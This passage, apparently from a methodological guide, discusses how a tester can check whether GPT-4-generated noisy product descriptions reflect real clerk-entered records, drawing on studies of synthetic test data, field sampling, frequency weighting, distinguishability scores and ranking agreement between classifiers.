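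The hate-speech results are weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured how often the classifier ranks a hateful text above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In the two later rounds, ICE raised this from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but these gains are about the size of the standard errors. Direct imitation lowered it slightly in both rounds.

Three common quality measures did not predict which generator would help. The first two columns below show the correctly labelled attacks in the inference task and how often they fooled the classifier.

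| | Correct labels | Attack success | Change in next-round accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | −4.6 points |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | +6.6 points |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | +10.9 points |

TextFooler scored better than direct imitation on both measures but was the worse choice for training. Its output was also more similar to the next round's human attacks, according to an automatic comparison. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee a useful generator, but three generators are too few to show that these measures are worthless, and ICE had both the best labels and the largest gain.

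This finding concerns training. A tester wants to estimate accuracy on field data, so it matters more directly whether the variants resemble field data in the ways that affect the classifier. The people in this study were also trying to cause errors, whereas clerks are not.

Direct imitation of human attacks improved next-round accuracy only when there were enough examples to learn from. Accuracy was 32.5% without any generated attacks, 30.8% with imitation of 500 human attacks, and 36.5% with imitation of about 1,000.

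### Do artificial tests predict real results?

Researchers in image classification faced the same problem earlier. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measured how much accuracy a range of models lost on artificially damaged photos and on naturally difficult images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles. It sorted 40 kinds of artificial damage into six families, such as blurs and colour distortions. The average correlation between the artificial and natural losses was about 0.67 when a test used six kinds of damage from only two families, about 0.72 when it used one kind from each of the six families, and about 0.75 when it used three from each. By analogy, a text test with only abbreviation and amputation might predict real performance less well than one that also included typos and other noise.

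For text, the most direct comparisons involve simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an AI agent succeeded at shopping tasks with real customers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and with customers played by a language model. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate between 67.0% and 75.9%.

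The simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39.0%. These errors would partly cancel out in an overall average. Chance probably explains some of the first gap, since each task had only five simulated attempts, and an agent that fails all five will tend to do better on further attempts, whether the customers are simulated or real.

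The simulation also fit some groups better than others. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over levels of difficulty, was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A set of product variants could similarly match one office's records but not another's.

Results differ somewhat even between groups of real people. Zhou and colleagues repeated their customer-service tasks with three separate groups of people and found an average gap of about 8 points between groups. The 16 simulators in their main comparison differed from people by about 10 to 22 points. Without the human baseline, the best simulator's 10-point gap would look like a serious failing, though it is only slightly larger than the average gap between groups of people.

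In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on a small real test set and used it to produce more examples of under-represented groups, such as older Black people in a census dataset. This gave more accurate estimates of a classifier's performance on such groups than the few real examples alone. But they worked with tables of data rather than text, and their generator had learned from real test data, unlike GPT-4 in the product study.

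Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, worked out how far generated data can be trusted. They divide all possible inputs into regions. In a simplified notation, their result for very large samples is

$$E_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ E_{\text{gen}}-\sum_i p_i d_i$$

$E_{\text{real}}$ and $E_{\text{gen}}$ are the classifier's error rates on real and generated data, $p_i$ is the share of real inputs in region $i$, and $d_i$ is the average difference in error between a generated and a real example from that region. If a classifier fails on 30% of generated inputs and the sum is 10 points, it must fail on at least 20% of real ones. The result assumes that generated inputs fall into the regions in the same proportions as real ones. Tests of the result have so far used only simulated data and tables, but the principle also applies to the product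 variants. A tester needs some real examples with known classes to calculate $d_i$.

### Collecting a small sample of field data

The tester should draw a random sample of the records users sent, regardless of how the classifier handled them. Someone then has to find each record's correct class, preferably from an invoice, photograph or product code as well as the text. Suggestions that users accepted are a poor substitute for labels, because a busy user may accept a wrong one. The tester should keep in the sample, and mark, any record whose text is too poor for anyone to classify, because the share of such records is useful to know.

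With $n$ records and a measured accuracy of $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 88%, the 95% margin of error is 4.5 points with 200 records and 2 points with 1,000. With a few hundred records, a tester can tell whether accuracy is nearer 88% or 96%, but can't measure it for each of 370 classes. Variants are still useful for measuring accuracy by class and for finding out which kind of damage causes the errors.

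*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) shows the danger of a very small sample. It tests whether models notice contradictions in company documents, using 282 artificial contradictions and 27 natural ones. The average difference in how well models recognised the two kinds was only 3.8 points, and the paper concludes that the artificial cases reproduce the difficulty of real ones. But it counted the two kinds as equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference stayed within 20 points either way. A test this loose could miss a serious problem, such as a classifier losing 15 points more on real text than on variants.

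### Comparing types and rates of noise

The tester can count abbreviations without knowing a record's class, so they can use many more records for this step. Amputation is harder to count because a field record usually has no clean original to compare it with.

Sometimes a product code solves this. The tester can look up "ALC820" in the catalogue, find the full description and see what the clerk changed. For other records, the tester can compare features that are visible without an original:

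- the number of words
- the share of words that don't appear in the catalogue or a dictionary
- the number of typos
- the use of capitals
- whether any word names the product

The tester should compare the spread of noise across records as well as the average. If people do the counting, they should see variants and field records mixed together without knowing which is which.

A medical example shows why generated data must be compared with real data rather than with assumptions about what real data should look like. Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, revised a set of artificial patient records that looked too sparse. The revision cut the share of patients with no entry complete enough to act on from 38.9% to 3.1%. In a reference set of operational records, that share was 30.5%, so the original set was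 much closer. Across all the features compared, the average difference from the reference set rose from 9.7 to 30.7.

Those artificial records also had far fewer gaps than the operational records, where the patient's race was unknown in 64.7% of cases and the language in 63.5%. Every version, including one the researchers had made unrealistic on purpose, passed the team's routine quality checks.

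### Weighting by frequency

A tester who knows how common each kind of noise is can estimate overall accuracy by multiplying each kind's share by the classifier's accuracy on it and adding the results. The table shows accuracies from the product study's Icecat tests and two mixes of records. Both mixes are invented, because Gholamian and colleagues don't report how often each kind of noise occurs.

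| | Clean | Amputated | Abbreviated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 accuracy (%) | 98.1 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy, five examples (%) | 96.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 93.6 |
| Invented mix with frequent noise | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Invented mix with rare noise | 90% | 4% | 4% | 2% |

For DeBERTaV3 and frequent noise, the sum is

$$0.5\times 98.1+0.2\times 85.6+0.2\times 76.0+0.1\times 66.7\approx 88.0$$

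When noise is rare, accuracy is about 96.1%. So the same test results are consistent with an error rate of one record in eight or one in 25.

The mix also affects which classifier to choose. GPT-3.5 would score about 95.8% with frequent noise, almost 8 points ahead of DeBERTaV3, and 96.5% with rare noise, less than half a point ahead. If amputated, abbreviated and combined records keep the same relative proportions, DeBERTaV3 becomes more accurate once they make up less than about 8% of the total. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers ran GPT-3.5 only once, but a firm with fairly tidy records could reasonably prefer the fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, which is also likely to be cheaper to run.

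This calculation assumes that a clerk's abbreviations are as hard for the classifier as GPT-4's, which a tester can check with the labelled sample. If the weighted estimate is 88% but the classifier gets only 80% of 200 field records right, the gap is larger than the margin of error (about 5.5 points), so the variants are too easy or the mix leaves something out. Typos are a likely omission, and adding them would require another set of variants.

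### Telling variants from field data

Counting reveals only the differences the tester thought to count. To look for others, the tester can mix equal numbers of variants and field records, train a separate classifier to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy on texts it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means the classifier labeled every text correctly.

Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, turn this accuracy, $a$, into a score:

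$$I=1-2\,|a-0.5|$$

A score of 1 means the classifier can't separate the two kinds of text, and 0 means it separates them perfectly. News headlines written by three small, old language models scored 0.04 to 0.09, which corresponds to a classifier accuracy of roughly 95% to 98%.

People can miss differences that a program finds easily. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), participants correctly told an ordinary language model's tweets from real ones 61.2% of the time. A detector trained on the same kind of text could identify the model's tweets perfectly when the model had written them from a topic alone. The reviewers who found GPT-4's product variants plausible could therefore have missed many differences from real text.

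The accuracy also limits how misleading the variants can be. If the best possible classifier can separate the two kinds of text with accuracy $a$, and the same text always has the same correct class, then the target classifier's accuracy on one kind can differ from its accuracy on the other by at most $2a-1$. For $a=0.6$, that is 20 points. For $a=0.95$, it is 90 points, which is too loose to be useful. In practice nobody has the best possible classifier, and a weak one may score 50% because it missed a real difference, so it is worth trying more than one.

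High accuracy is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the test is bad. If every GPT-4 abbreviation ends in a full stop and clerks never use one, a program can tell their abbreviations apart perfectly, yet the full stop may have no effect on DeBERTaV3. The tester can check whether it does by removing the full stops and running DeBERTaV3 again.

The classifier can also distinguish generated variants from field records by subject matter instead of noise. Icecat contains only electronics, so if a firm also ships shoes, the classifier could identify many field records by product alone. The tester should therefore generate variants from clean descriptions of the same products that appear in the field sample. All variants of one description should go into either the training data or the test data, not both. It also helps to train the same classifier to distinguish two random halves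 of the field data. Accuracy well above 50% means something is wrong with the setup.

### Putting real examples in the prompt

If the variants differ from field data in ways that matter, the tester can add real records to the generator's prompt. It is best to pair each clean description with what the clerk wrote, because the pair shows the change. Choosing new pairs at random for each request should help reproduce the variety in the records, including descriptions that clerks barely altered. A fixed set of striking examples would make the generator more likely to repeat them.

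The evidence for this step is indirect. In *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on real posts cut the detector's accuracy by nearly 30 points. People's accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 53.9%. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, usually with far more examples than fit in a prompt, so a handful of pairs may achieve less. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that even fine-tuning on a few hundred records might not be enough.

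The generator may also copy its examples. When Simionescu and Costa replaced a growing share of generated data with exact copies of real training examples, the data mixed more closely with real examples but became less useful for improving a classifier. Copied phrases in product variants would make the variants look realistic without testing anything new. The tester should therefore keep the records in the prompt separate from those used for checking, and search the output for copies. If the rates of noise are still wrong, the tester can generate extra variants and select a set that matches the field rates instead of rewriting the prompt again.

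Real records can contain client names or commercial secrets. A firm that can't send them to an outside provider could remove the sensitive parts, or run an open model on its own computers.

### Do both tests rank the classifiers alike?

A test that is too easy can still put the candidates in the right order. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree by looking at every pair of classifiers. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

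$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On clean Icecat text, with five examples for each prompted model, the order by accuracy was GPT-4, DeBERTaV3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On the combined variants, DeBERTaV3 fell to last place and the others kept their order. Two of the six pairs changed places, so $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx 0.33$. The clean test would therefore have been a poor guide to the ranking on the variants. A tester wants to know whether the variants are a better guide than the clean test to the ranking on field data.

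van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, made this kind of comparison for systems that look up documents before answering. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four collections of documents, and the researchers compared the results with those for about 100 human questions per collection. In two of the collections, the human questions came from real users of a software company's assistants.

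When the researchers compared four ways of searching the documents, the two sets of questions produced mostly similar rankings. The average $\tau$ was between 0.67 and 0.84 on the measures of answer quality where the rankings agreed best. When they compared five language models, the rankings often disagreed, and some were partly reversed. The researchers suspect that the generated questions differed too much from the human ones and were written in a style that favoured certain models. GPT-4o was also one of the five models.

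In the search experiment, the systems also did consistently worse on the human questions, which were often vaguer than the generated ones. So the generated questions were a fairly good guide to the best search settings, even though they made every system look better than it was.

The product study compares models of very different designs, so it is closer to the comparison where the rankings disagreed. A tester should therefore check the ranking with the actual candidates, because variants that correctly rank five versions of DeBERTaV3 may not correctly rank DeBERTaV3 against GPT-4. If the rankings differ, a crossed design with several generators can show whether patterns in one generator's output are responsible.

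With only a few candidates, rankings can easily agree by luck. Two classifiers will be in the same order half the time by chance, and four will match exactly one time in 24. Small differences in the field sample are also unreliable. If two classifiers disagree on 20 of 200 records, and one is right on 11 of them and the other on nine, the one-point gap in accuracy is almost no evidence of which is better. If the split is 18 to two, the tester can be fairly confident in the ranking, even though the sample is too small to measure either classifier's accuracy precisely.
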